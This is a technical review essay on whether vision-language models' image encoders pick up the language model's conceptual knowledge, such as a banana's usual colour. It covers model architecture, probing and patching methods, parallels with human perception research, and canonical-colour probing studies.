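# Whether image encoders in vision-language models are sensitive to the language model's conceptual knowledge

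## The question and the parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually build one from two networks, an image encoder that turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers) and a language model that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a passage word by word. The language model contributes conceptual knowledge, which is knowledge of what is generally true of a kind of thing. For example, bananas are yellow, a sparrow is a bird, and a worker standing close to an excavator is in danger. The question is whether this knowledge changes what the image encoder computes, or only what the rest of the system does with the encoder's output.

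A grey photograph of a banana shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose a user asks what colour the object is and the model answers "yellow". The encoder may have learned from many photographs that things with this shape and texture are yellow, so its vectors for the grey picture already contain information about the colour. Or the vectors may have conveyed only that the object is a banana, and the language model filled in the colour from what it had learned from text. The picture may hardly have affected the answer, since people mostly write "yellow" when they mention the colour of bananas (researchers call such a tendency a language prior). Or the word "colour" in the question may have changed the image's vectors at some stage of processing.

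A model's answer alone does not separate these cases. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) asked three vision-language models for the visible colour of objects in grey pictures. The pictures covered 708 kinds of object, and each model correctly answered grey for fewer than a quarter of those kinds. Expected colours could explain the errors, but so could habits of answering, so the researchers mostly studied the internal vectors, training simple classifiers to read colour from them.

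### From pixels to an answer

In most current models, the encoder is a transformer that cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that combine information across patches. The output is a grid of vectors, one for each patch. V(I) denotes this output for an image I.

The language model cannot use V(I) directly, because its own vectors have a different length and meaning. A small network called the connector converts the encoder's vectors into image tokens, which enter the language model alongside the tokens of the user's question. In Qwen3-VL, a widely used family of open models, the connector has two layers and merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the image tokens in the preceding Qwen generation as sitting in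 the context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model then produces its answer one token at a time.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the same path as three functions. With E for the encoder, P for the connector, f for the language model, q for the question and a for the answer, and with the notation adapted slightly:

V(I) = E(I)

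Z = P(V(I))

p(a | I, q) = f(a | [Z ; q])

The square brackets mean that the image tokens Z and the question form a single sequence. The model's parts can differ greatly in size. In Lee and colleagues' system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the connector 50 million and the language model 743 billion.

The question q first appears in the third line. The encoder receives no text and finishes before the language model starts, so with fixed weights, changing the prompt cannot change V(I). The encoder produces the same grid of vectors for the grey banana whether the user asks about its colour, asks whether it is ripe, explains that it is plastic, or asks nothing. For a model of this design, this follows from the order of computation and needs no experiment to confirm it. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) calls such encoders "query-agnostic" and traces the design to the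 common practice of training image encoders on their own before attaching them to a language model.

If an engineer swaps in a language model that has more knowledge of bananas or excavators and leaves the encoder's weights alone, V(I) does not change. If V(I) has lost a detail, such as a thin cable across a walkway, a prompt to look carefully cannot restore it from that output. The language model can at best guess that a cable is there because walkways on building sites tend to have them. Some systems crop a picture and send the enlarged piece through the encoder again. This often helps, but it gives the encoder a new image without changing the function that maps images to vectors.

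Some newer designs add more connections between the encoder and the language model, but these all still run from encoder to language model. Qwen3-VL, for example, also takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model. The exceptions are "native" models such as Fuyu, EVE and NEO, which *From Pixels to Words* (2026) reviews. These have no separate encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the same transformer that reads the text. V(I) has no clear referent in these models, so one would have to ask about particular layers instead.

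### How knowledge could still get in

This structure means the prompt cannot affect a standard encoder whose weights are fixed. Language could still influence the image representation by four routes: captions used to train the encoder, training signals sent back from the language model, text deliberately fed into an encoder of a different design, and changes to the image tokens after they leave the encoder.

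**Captions.** Most encoders in current vision-language models began with contrastive image-text training, the method behind CLIP and SigLIP. The set-up has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and a large supply of images with captions. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes a similarity score s_ij between every image i and every caption j. Training then pushes up the N scores of true pairs and pushes down the rest. In CLIP the loss for image i is

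−log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ]

with a matching term for each caption, so that every image has to pick its own caption out of the whole batch. SigLIP treats each of the N² combinations as a separate yes-or-no decision. Either way the image encoder learns to keep whatever helps to tell captions apart, and that is to a large extent what people find worth mentioning.

Encoders with this history do well as parts of larger systems. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by how well the vision-language models built on them score on average across eleven benchmarks, and versions of SigLIP2 hold the top nine places. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares a language-aligned encoder with DINOv3, which learns from images alone, at 300 million parameters each. DINOv3 was excellent at purely visual tasks, but the vision-language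 model built on it learned slowly.

Language does shape the encoder by this route, but the knowledge comes from the captions and from a text encoder that usually plays no part in the finished system. If the encoder's training ended before the language model was attached, the encoder cannot have learned anything from that model. We also should not attribute all of an encoder's general knowledge to captions. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, but photographs show it, and Chen and colleagues could read an object's usual colour from grey pictures even in encoders trained without any text.

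**Training signals from the language model.** After the parts are joined, developers train the combined system on images with questions and answers. *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard objective: raise the probability of each token of the correct answer, given the image and the prompt. The error L arises at the language model's output and travels backwards through the system. If the encoder's weights φ are free to move, the chain rule gives their share of the correction, schematically, as

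∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂Z · ∂Z/∂V · ∂V/∂φ

The first factor measures how the answer would improve if the image tokens changed slightly. Computing it requires going back through every layer of the language model, so it depends on that model's weights and therefore on what the model has learned about the world. Of the four routes, this is the only one through which the attached language model's knowledge can reach the encoder in the standard design.

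A well-informed language model could in principle make its encoder represent less about the things that are usually true. Suppose the language model already completes "yellow" correctly as soon as the image tokens indicate a banana. The error on colour questions about ordinary bananas is then small, so training does little to make the encoder represent the colour itself. Experiments are needed to show whether the language model's knowledge increases or reduces what the encoder learns.

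The training schedule determines whether the language model can influence the image encoder. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three parts on roughly two trillion more. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) keeps the encoder frozen (unchanged) for the first two of three stages and updates it only in the last. Lee and colleagues say that most current models are made by updating the encoder and language model together, but they trained only the connector in their own system. Their encoder came from another company's model, Kimi K2.6, so any language model that may have influenced it was not the one it is now connected to.

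Captions rewritten by a model are a mixed case. Qwen3-VL's developers, for example, had an earlier vision-language model rewrite and enrich the captions in their training data. An encoder trained on such captions can acquire knowledge from a language model other than the one it is attached to. As synthetic captions become more common, caption writers' knowledge is getting harder to distinguish from language models' knowledge.

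**Text fed into the encoder.** A designer can let the encoder take the question as a second input. V(I) becomes V(I, q), and the structural fact no longer applies. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) does this in response to what it describes as the conventional use of the encoder as a "static feature extractor". In the *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*, the representation of the question comes either from a separate text encoder or from the language model's input embeddings, the table in which the model looks up each word before any of its layers has run. The encoder therefore receives the question, which contains much less than the language model could say about its subject.

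After image tokens leave the encoder, each layer of the language model rewrites the vectors at their positions. These layers hold the language model's knowledge, so they could infer "yellow" from "banana" and add it to the vectors. The prompt may also affect the vectors, but if each position can read only what precedes it, image tokens pick up the content of a question only when the question comes first. Lee and colleagues place the image tokens before the question, while *Predictive Regularization* puts the text first.

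An effect of this kind happens in the language model, after the encoder has computed V(I), and does not change V(I). It may still be large, and it may deserve to be called a change in how the system represents the picture. But finding "yellow" in the middle layers of the language model does not show whether that information came from the encoder.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over a human version of this question since the 1940s, and the grey banana example comes from their work. In *Memory modulates color appearance*, Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues (2006) asked 14 observers to adjust the colour of a fruit on a screen until it looked grey. The observers set a banana slightly blue, as if a truly grey one still looked a little yellow. Across fruits, they overshot grey by 4 to 13 per cent of the distance to the fruit's typical colour, but they did not do this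 with plain discs or patches of noise. Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues took this for a direct effect of knowledge on colour sensation. However, *Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous* describes the effect as extremely controversial, with many researchers doubting that it exists.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known case against such effects in *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999). He calls a system cognitively penetrable if the function it computes changes with a person's beliefs and goals in a way that makes sense given their content. He argues that early vision, the stage that works out surfaces and shapes, is impenetrable. For example, knowing that the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long does not make them look equal. On his account, knowledge can act only before this stage, by directing attention, and after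 it, when the viewer recognises what the shapes are. Novices quickly became experts at telling the sex of day-old chicks once they were told where to look, which suggests that expert chicken sexers had learned where to direct their attention rather than acquired a new way of seeing. A reply published alongside the article, *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), objects that early vision is at best one component of perception, and that most knowledge-based theories were never about that component.

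Later experiments tested whether language affects perception as it happens. In *Language can boost otherwise unseen objects into visual awareness* (2013), Lupyan and Ward showed a picture to one eye while patterns flashed to the other eye kept people from consciously seeing it. Participants only had to report whether they saw anything. They were better at detecting the object after hearing its name ("pumpkin" before a hidden pumpkin) and worse after hearing a wrong word. In *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Linguistic Influence on Perception* (2025), Slivac, Hagoort and Flecken suggest that a word activates visual features of the thing it names, which makes a matching picture easier to detect, though they say the mechanism is still under debate. A standard image encoder has no counterpart to this effect because it doesn't receive the word.

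In *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues scanned 33 stroke patients while they looked at grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether each is typically red. They measured how closely activity in the visual cortex resembled the vectors of CLIP's image encoder and those of MoCo, an encoder trained without text. The more intact the nerve tract from the visual cortex to a language region in the left hemisphere, the more closely the activity resembled CLIP's vectors (a correlation of 0.41) and the less closely it resembled MoCo's (−0.51). The corresponding tract on the right showed neither pattern. This is suggestive evidence that language affects activity in the human visual cortex, though the sample is small, the regression that identified this tract did not correct for testing six tracts, and the task itself required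 colour knowledge. Language influenced CLIP's image encoder only during training, and the study used the encoder only for comparison with brain activity, so it is not evidence that language affects the encoder while it runs.

The stroke study leaves open whether language modulates the visual cortex from moment to moment or the cortex reorganised itself in the months after the stroke. Pylyshyn also needs to distinguish momentary effects from lasting changes. He accepts that practice can alter early vision, as when people get better at telling textures apart, but denies that this is penetration, because the improvement is confined to the trained eye and the trained spot on the retina and does not depend on what the person believes.

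The question "Does knowledge affect seeing?" can therefore be answered only once we specify where and when. In a vision-language model, the place may be V(I), the image tokens at some layer, or the final answer, and the time may be training or use. During use, a standard encoder is more strictly closed to outside knowledge than anything Pylyshyn claimed for people, because the language model cannot influence it even through attention. But the encoder's weights contain knowledge from earlier training. Its vectors already separate bananas from lemons, which in Pylyshyn's scheme is the work of recognition and comes after early vision. An encoder can thus have learned to link bananas with yellow even though mentioning bananas in the prompt makes no difference to what it computes.

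## How influence on an encoder is measured

Inspecting an encoder's vectors doesn't reveal whether they link bananas with yellow, so researchers train classifiers on the vectors, alter them while the model is running, or remove something and see what fails. These methods can show what the vectors contain and whether the model uses it, but not where the encoder got it. Finding the source requires comparing systems that differ in only one respect, such as the language model used in training.

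### Reading a property from the vectors

The usual first step is a linear probe. Researchers pass labelled images through the encoder with its weights frozen and store one vector h per image, often the average over all patches. They then fit a logistic regression, which gives each possible label k the probability

p(k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

Training adjusts only w and b, usually with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. If the probe predicts the property well on new images, a weighted sum of the encoder's activations is enough to recover it.

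A probe performs well only if it beats a classifier that ignores the picture. In their study of grey pictures, Chen and colleagues probed for ten usual colours. White was the most common, so always answering "white" would give a majority baseline of 13.98 per cent.

They also tested each probe only on kinds of object that were absent from its training data. If pictures of bananas had appeared in both sets, the probe could have learned that banana-like vectors get the label "yellow", and the link between bananas and yellow would be in the probe rather than in the encoder. With bananas held out, the probe has to apply what it learned from lemons and daffodils, which works only if the encoder's vectors for yellow things have something in common. This shared feature need not be colour. If many of the yellow things in the set were fruit, a probe could label some objects correctly by recognising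 fruit.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them has memorised which word gets which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe could therefore have learned almost any labelling, which its accuracy on the real task alone would not reveal.

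Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe memorise. Similarly, when researchers compare two image encoders by probe accuracy alone, the encoder with the higher accuracy could be the less selective one.

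*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unlike natural language and possibly trivial, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the vectors come from an untrained model, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. For the colour study, I think holding out kinds of object serves most of the same purpose as a control task, because no probe can predict a randomly assigned colour for a kind of object that was not in its training data.

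A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one. An encoder might mark yellow things by giving two of its numbers the same sign, and all other things by giving them opposite signs. The information would be there, but no weighted sum of the two numbers could recover it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a real case in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones. So if linear accuracy falls after training, the encoder may have lost the information or only rearranged it.

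Probing a later stage can sometimes show that an encoder's output contains information that a probe of the encoder missed. In mPLUG-Owl, one of the vision-language models that Chen and colleagues examined, a linear probe recognised objects poorly from the encoder's output but much better from the connector's. The connector gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained the information that distinguishes the objects. The argument is weaker for an object's usual colour, because a later network that recognises a banana could supply "yellow" from its own weights.

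### Testing whether the model uses it

A property may be easy to recover from the vectors and still play no part in the answer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, by deleting what a probe had found. If u is a direction of length 1 that a probe relies on, one can remove it from a vector h by computing

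h′ = h − (h · u) u

Other directions may contain the same information, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe beat the baseline.

Probes identified whether a word began or ended a phrase with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of about 59. Deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which stayed at 94 per cent. (When the words were hidden from BERT, as in its original training, accuracy fell by one or two points.) Deleting information about detailed parts of speech in the same way reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94 to 12 per cent.

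Any deletion can do damage, so this method needs a control that removes equally many random directions. For parts of speech, the random deletion left accuracy at 56 per cent, which means that much of the damage came from losing that particular information. The control gives weaker evidence for grammatical relations, where the deletion removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and left accuracy at 7 per cent, but random deletion left it at only 12 per cent. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations. The comparison with random directions would not have shown this alone, but accuracy recovered to 74 per cent when they supplied the correct relations and retrained the layers that followed.

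*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap inside a single probe. The researchers took a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B, broke its direction into smaller features, and removed these in groups. Removing features that mattered to the probe but had little influence on the model's output changed 6 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered to both changed 13 to 27 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent.

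**Activation patching** copies vectors from one run into another instead of deleting them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. First the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers store its internal vectors. Then it reads "The Colosseum is in". Finally it reads the Colosseum sentence again, but with one component's vectors replaced by the stored ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied vectors contain information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the rest of the model uses it.

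For a visual example, take two photographs of a building site that differ only in whether a cable lies across the walkway. The model has to say whether it is safe to walk there, and P is the probability of the answer "safe". The researchers copy some vectors from the run on the safe picture into the run on the unsafe one and compute the normalised recovery

R = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

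Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 0.2 for the unsafe picture, 0.9 for the safe one and 0.55 after patching. Then R = 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5, so the copied vectors restored half of the difference. An R of 0 would mean they restored none of it, and an R of 1 all of it. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) use this measure to trace safety judgements in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*.

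R depends on the scale used to measure the model's output. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer to compare raw scores, which the model converts into probabilities. Their reason is that adding 2 to a raw score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting score. If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only answers, the difference between their raw scores is log(P / (1 − P)). On that scale, R in the example is 0.44 instead of 0.5.

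Copying the vectors from the safe run into the unsafe one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the safe answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for it. For example, if a model warns of danger only when it detects both a worker and an excavator, patching in the worker alone will not produce the warning in a picture that has neither, even though the model needs it. But if either of two detectors is enough, disabling one changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no role.

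Patching can only detect what differs between the two inputs. Swapping a banana for a lemon will not show where the model represents yellow, since both are yellow, but swapping it for a plum might. Some researchers corrupt the input with random noise instead. Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak effect two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect that noisy inputs disrupt the model's normal processing, and recommend swapping.

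A more basic limit of patching is that it doesn't reveal what shaped the encoder's weights, because both runs use the same ones. Copying the encoder's entire output for picture B into a run on picture A gives the language model exactly the input it would get from B, so R is 1 whatever the encoder has learned. Copying only a few patches, or copying at a later layer, shows more about how the model uses the picture, but it has the same limit.

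**Steering** adds a direction to the vectors. Researchers usually subtract the average vector for one condition from the average for the other, then add some multiple of the difference during a new run. Adding any vector might disturb the answer, so the standard control is a random vector of the same length. In Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' work, random vectors recovered at most 5 per cent of the difference between verdicts. If the chosen vector does much better than this, adding it is enough to change the answer. This doesn't show whether the model normally relies on that direction, but researchers can test that by removing the direction with the formula above.

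**Attention knockout** stops one position in a transformer from taking information directly from another through attention. Attention computes a score for each available position and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set chosen scores to minus infinity in several consecutive layers at a time, which made the corresponding weights zero. When they blocked attention from the last position to the words that name the subject of a sentence, the probability of the model's original answer dropped by up to 60 per cent, depending on the layers. This suggests that the last position takes information directly from the subject in those layers.

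If blocking a connection does not reduce a model's performance, the information may have moved across in an earlier layer or may be taking another route. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes how the content of a question still reaches the answer through the tokens between them. Blocking a connection may also cause a model to switch routes. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used patching to show that Qwen3-VL normally recognises objects by reading the image tokens directly at the last position. When they blocked this route, the model got the information through the question's tokens instead and maintained its performance. A researcher who saw only the blocking result might have thought that the direct route was unimportant.

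Knockout is of no use for separating a standard encoder from the prompt, because there is no connection to block.

### Removing an input or part of the training data

Ablation can also remove an input. When Salazar and colleagues removed the pictures from questions about the relative positions of objects, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on natural images fell from 85 to 26 per cent, about what guessing among four answers would give. The model therefore needed the pictures for these questions. If it had still scored 60 per cent, habits of answering would probably have explained much of its success. A narrower version removes only one property of the picture, such as colour in the grey photographs of bananas.

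Removing a class of training examples tests more directly where an encoder's knowledge came from, but it requires retraining the model. *VisualBERT* (2019), which describes an early model that processes image regions and text in one transformer, reports that versions trained without paired images and captions performed worse. To test whether an encoder learns the usual colours of objects from captions, one could train it without any caption that contains a colour word, then compare it with an encoder trained with equally many captions removed at random. A difference would show that the colour words contributed. If there was none, the encoder might have learned the colours from the photographs.

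### Comparisons that bear on the encoder

Each of the following comparisons keeps part of the system fixed and varies something connected with language.

**The same image with different prompts.** In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) placed different questions before the same pictures of coloured shapes, then probed the image tokens inside the language model for whether the question referred to a given shape. The pixels and the encoder were the same for every question, so they cannot explain a difference in the probe results. The researchers also used control prompts to rule out the possibility that any text before the picture would have the same effect. The probes stayed at chance when the text was empty, described all the shapes, or described shapes that were not there.

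Such a change may or may not involve conceptual knowledge. To mark the red shapes after a question about red shapes, the model has to understand the question, but it doesn't need to know anything about the world beyond the picture. The comparison also tests the encoder itself only in designs where the encoder receives the text.

**The same encoder before and after joint training.** Chen and colleagues compared the original CLIP and SigLIP encoders with the versions inside finished vision-language models, at the same image resolution. The encoder's design and earlier training are the same in both versions, so they can't explain any differences. But joint training adds new images and tasks as well as the language model. Training on charts and documents might change an encoder in the same way even if the language model had no conceptual knowledge.

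Training copies of the same encoder with different language models on the same data ensures that the data can't explain differences between the encoders. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one SigLIP2 encoder with Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same images and training methods. They then detached the encoders and probed them on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs labeled by object category. After preference training, the encoder trained with the largest language model scored 4.4 points higher than the one trained with the smallest.

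The choice of language model therefore affects the encoder. But a model with 7 billion parameters knows more facts than one with 0.5 billion and is also wider, deeper and generally more capable. The researchers suggest that larger language models send back a more informative training signal. They may well be right, but that explanation does not require any particular piece of knowledge to have reached the encoder.

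One way to measure the language model's influence is to compare training with a pretrained language model against training with a randomly initialised one of the same size and design. Any difference in the results must then come from what pretraining put into the weights. Besides facts, that includes grammar and a general ability to process sequences, and pretrained weights may simply make the whole system easier to train. The difference between the two language models also shrinks during training, because the random one learns from captions. VisualBERT did somewhat worse when it started from random weights instead of BERT's, but the drop was smaller than its developers had expected. They suspect that it learned many of the same things from the captions.

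Two recent studies compared image encoders initialized from a language model's weights with encoders initialized from random weights. *Penguin-VL* (2026) reports an average score of 34.6 on five benchmarks with the language model's weights and 31.3 with random weights, and attributes the gain to the language model's skill with sequences. In *Let ViT Speak* (2026), starting from the language model Qwen3-0.6B did not produce stronger visual features than starting from random weights. The paper's explanation is that a model that already predicts captions well has less need to learn from the image. *Penguin-VL* scored complete vision-language models, while *Let ViT Speak* scored frozen features, which may account for some of the disagreement. Neither study directly tests what happens when a knowledgeable language model trains a separate encoder.

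### Two language models that differ in one concept

To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would need two language models that differ only in one thing they have been taught. They could invent a fruit, call it a velm, and write a few thousand sentences about how it grows and tastes. One copy of a language model would train on a version in which ripe velms are blue, and another on the same sentences with "orange" in place of "blue". The two copies would then have nearly equal general skill and amounts of training.

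Each language model would get an identical copy of an encoder and a connector. Both systems would train on the same images in the same order, with the encoder's weights free to change. Some images would be grey drawings of velms, with questions about how many there are or where they lie, and no answer would mention their colour. The researchers would then detach the encoders, give both the same new grey drawings, and apply colour probes trained on other objects. If the probes tend towards blue for one encoder and orange for the other, the difference must come from what the language models had learned, unless the two training runs diverged by chance. To account for that possibility, the researchers should repeat the experiment with many invented objects and swap which model learns which colour.

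If the probes showed no difference, this would be weaker evidence. An encoder has little need to represent the colour of velms in order to count them, so the language model's knowledge might have had no opportunity to affect the encoder.

A second version could test whether an encoder has less to learn when its language model can already guess the colour. One language model would know that velms are blue, and the other would have read nothing about their colour. Both systems would train on colour photographs of blue velms and answer questions about their colour. The researchers would then show both encoders orange velms. If the informed model's encoder separated orange velms from blue ones less well than the other encoder did, the language model's knowledge would have made its encoder less sensitive to what the picture shows.

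## Canonical colour as a test of what an encoder knows

Chen and colleagues test conceptual knowledge with an object's canonical colour, meaning the colour that people associate with that kind of thing. This makes a convenient test because a researcher can remove the colour from a photograph and leave the object's shape and texture in place. If a probe still recovers "yellow" from an encoder's vectors for a grey banana, the probe cannot be relying on yellow pixels.

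### How the study worked

The researchers took pairs of objects and colours from an earlier dataset and added more from Wikidata, a public database of facts, keeping only entries that list a single colour. They reduced the colours to ten basic ones. Pokémon characters dominated the Wikidata entries, so the researchers kept only 50 of them. The final set has 708 kinds of object, with up to five pictures of each. The number of kinds for each usual colour ranges from 48 for grey to 99 for white.

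They converted every picture to grey and then equalised its brightness, spreading the pixel values evenly between black and white. Without equalisation, a probe could guess colour from brightness, because yellow things tend to look lighter than brown ones even in a grey photograph. Equalisation lowered probe accuracy from 48.6 to 43.8 per cent for the base-sized version of DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone.

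For each layer of an encoder, the researchers averaged the vectors over all patches and trained a linear probe to choose among the ten colours. They trained it on four fifths of the kinds of object and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every kind. They combined the predictions for all pictures of one kind into a single answer. They also trained a second probe to identify which of the 708 kinds of object a picture showed, using pictures of every kind for training and held-out pictures for testing.

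Some trace of the original colour might survive the conversion to grey. To check this, the researchers paired pictures of objects in their usual colours with pictures of the same objects in other colours, such as a blue strawberry, and turned both grey. A probe for the altered colour scored close to its majority baseline, while probes for the usual colour scored well above theirs on both grey versions. The surviving information therefore reflects the object's usual colour rather than its colour in the original picture.

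### Encoders that learned without captions

At their best layers, the five encoders gave similar results on the grey pictures: 43.8 per cent for DINOv2, 42.4 for SigLIP, 41.5 for CLIP, 40.3 for ViT-MAE and 40.2 for Swin-V2. The majority baseline is 14 per cent. The differences are too small to rank the encoders, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for DINOv2 runs from 37.0 to 50.7.

With colour left in the pictures, the same kind of probe reached 76 to 82 per cent, so visible colour is much easier to recover than usual colour. These figures also suggest that a perfect score is out of reach, perhaps partly because each label comes from a single Wikidata entry. *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* (2021) accepted an object only if at least 8 of 11 people agreed on its colour, which left 109 objects. Such agreement is better evidence than a Wikidata entry that people associate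 an object with one colour.

CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions. DINOv2 and ViT-MAE learned without them, DINOv2 by matching the outputs of two networks given the same picture, and ViT-MAE by filling in hidden patches.

These results show that an encoder can learn usual colours without captions, so finding the usual colour of bananas in a vision-language model's encoder is no evidence that it came from the language model. The results do not show where CLIP learned these colours, because CLIP was trained on both photographs and captions.

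Swin-V2 is a less clear case, because it learned from category labels. The Hugging Face page for the version that Chen and colleagues used shows it sorting a photograph into one of about 21,000 categories. The page is titled *Swin Transformer v2 (tiny-sized model)*, but the model is the base-sized one. *Swin Transformer V2* (2021) describes training without labels only for the largest model in the family. Labels contain far less language than captions, but they reflect people's decisions about which things count as the same kind.

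Image-only training can also involve some language, since photographs contain text on shop signs and packaging. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed words on background pictures and tested whether encoders gave similar vectors to words with related meanings. In DINOv3-H, a large image-only encoder from the generation after DINOv2, 60 per cent of country names had their capital among the ten nearest of 1,560 other words. CLIP's base model reached 55 per cent. The base versions of DINOv2 and ViT-MAE scored zero, so they probably did not learn usual colours by reading. This is harder to rule out for DINOv3.

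In Chen and colleagues' results, an encoder's size matters more than whether it was trained on captions. As DINOv2 grew from 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters, its accuracy on the equalised grey pictures rose from 41.8 to 43.8, 46.0 and 48.0 per cent. The version with 304 million parameters scored 46.0 per cent, while a CLIP encoder of the same size scored 43.0 or 43.9, depending on image resolution. This comparison is fairer than the one between the base models, where CLIP used much larger patches than DINOv2.

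### Whether captions help with other knowledge

Colour is only one property, and an unusually visible one. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) probed encoders for 278 properties of 1,854 kinds of object, including "has 4 legs", "tastes good" and "is dangerous". They asked the language model GPT-4o which objects have which properties. They then averaged each encoder's vectors over ordinary colour photographs of each object, trained a separate linear probe for each property, and again tested it on objects it had not been trained on.

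Their measure is the F1 score minus the score expected from random guessing at the property's true frequency. F1 falls when a probe misses objects that have the property or includes objects that don't. SigLIP averaged 50.1 points, CLIP 48.4, DINOv2 44.5 and ViT-MAE 35.6. An untrained copy of SigLIP scored 15.4. Gemma, a language model trained only on text, scored 49.8.

The encoders trained on captions scored about four to six points higher than DINOv2, but the captions may not be the reason. CLIP and SigLIP also trained on more images, with 400 million image-caption pairs for CLIP and about 4 billion for SigLIP, compared with 142 million images for DINOv2. The labels also came from a language model, which may favour encoders that learned to group things as people do in writing.

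Oneata and colleagues describe Swin-V2, which scored 47.0, as trained without labels. MaxViT, which was trained with labels on the same images, scored 43.3, so they infer that category labels may be harmful. But it seems very likely that Swin-V2 also learned from labels. The study used the large version, which *Swin Transformer V2* lists among the models pre-trained on ImageNet-22K, and that paper mentions no self-supervised stage. If Swin-V2 did learn from labels, the comparison gives no reason to think they are harmful. Its score would show that an encoder can come within 1.4 points of CLIP with 14 million labelled images and no captions.

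The caption-trained encoders also did well on properties that one might expect to find mainly in text, such as what a thing is for. For "is dangerous", CLIP's image encoder scored 44.8 and Swin-V2 38.7, but the language model Gemma scored higher than both, at 51.0.

A probe can also succeed on many of these properties by detecting a broad category. Things that taste good, for example, are nearly all food. Oneata and colleagues found that every encoder's probes did better on properties that coincide with a broad category (correlation 0.59 for CLIP and 0.55 for DINOv2). Probes on the image encoders also mistakenly assigned four legs to a tablecloth, presumably because tablecloths appear on tables.

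*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of captions from the effect of the data by training two encoders of the same design on the same 10 million images. One used CLIP's method with captions, and the other used DINO, the image-only predecessor of DINOv2. Linear probes on ImageNet's general categories scored 65.8 per cent for CLIP and 66.4 for DINO. Captions helped a lot with car models (74.7 against 54.1), less with bird species (52.3 against 43.0), and not at all with flowers (78.7 against 80.7).

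Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of pictures that only one of the two encoders, CLIP or DINO, treated as similar. CLIP tended to group pictures by the kind of object or the text in them, while DINO responded more to colours and visual style. When the team built vision-language models on each encoder, those using CLIP scored 7.5 points higher on questions that required reading text in the picture, and scores were nearly the same on most other tasks.

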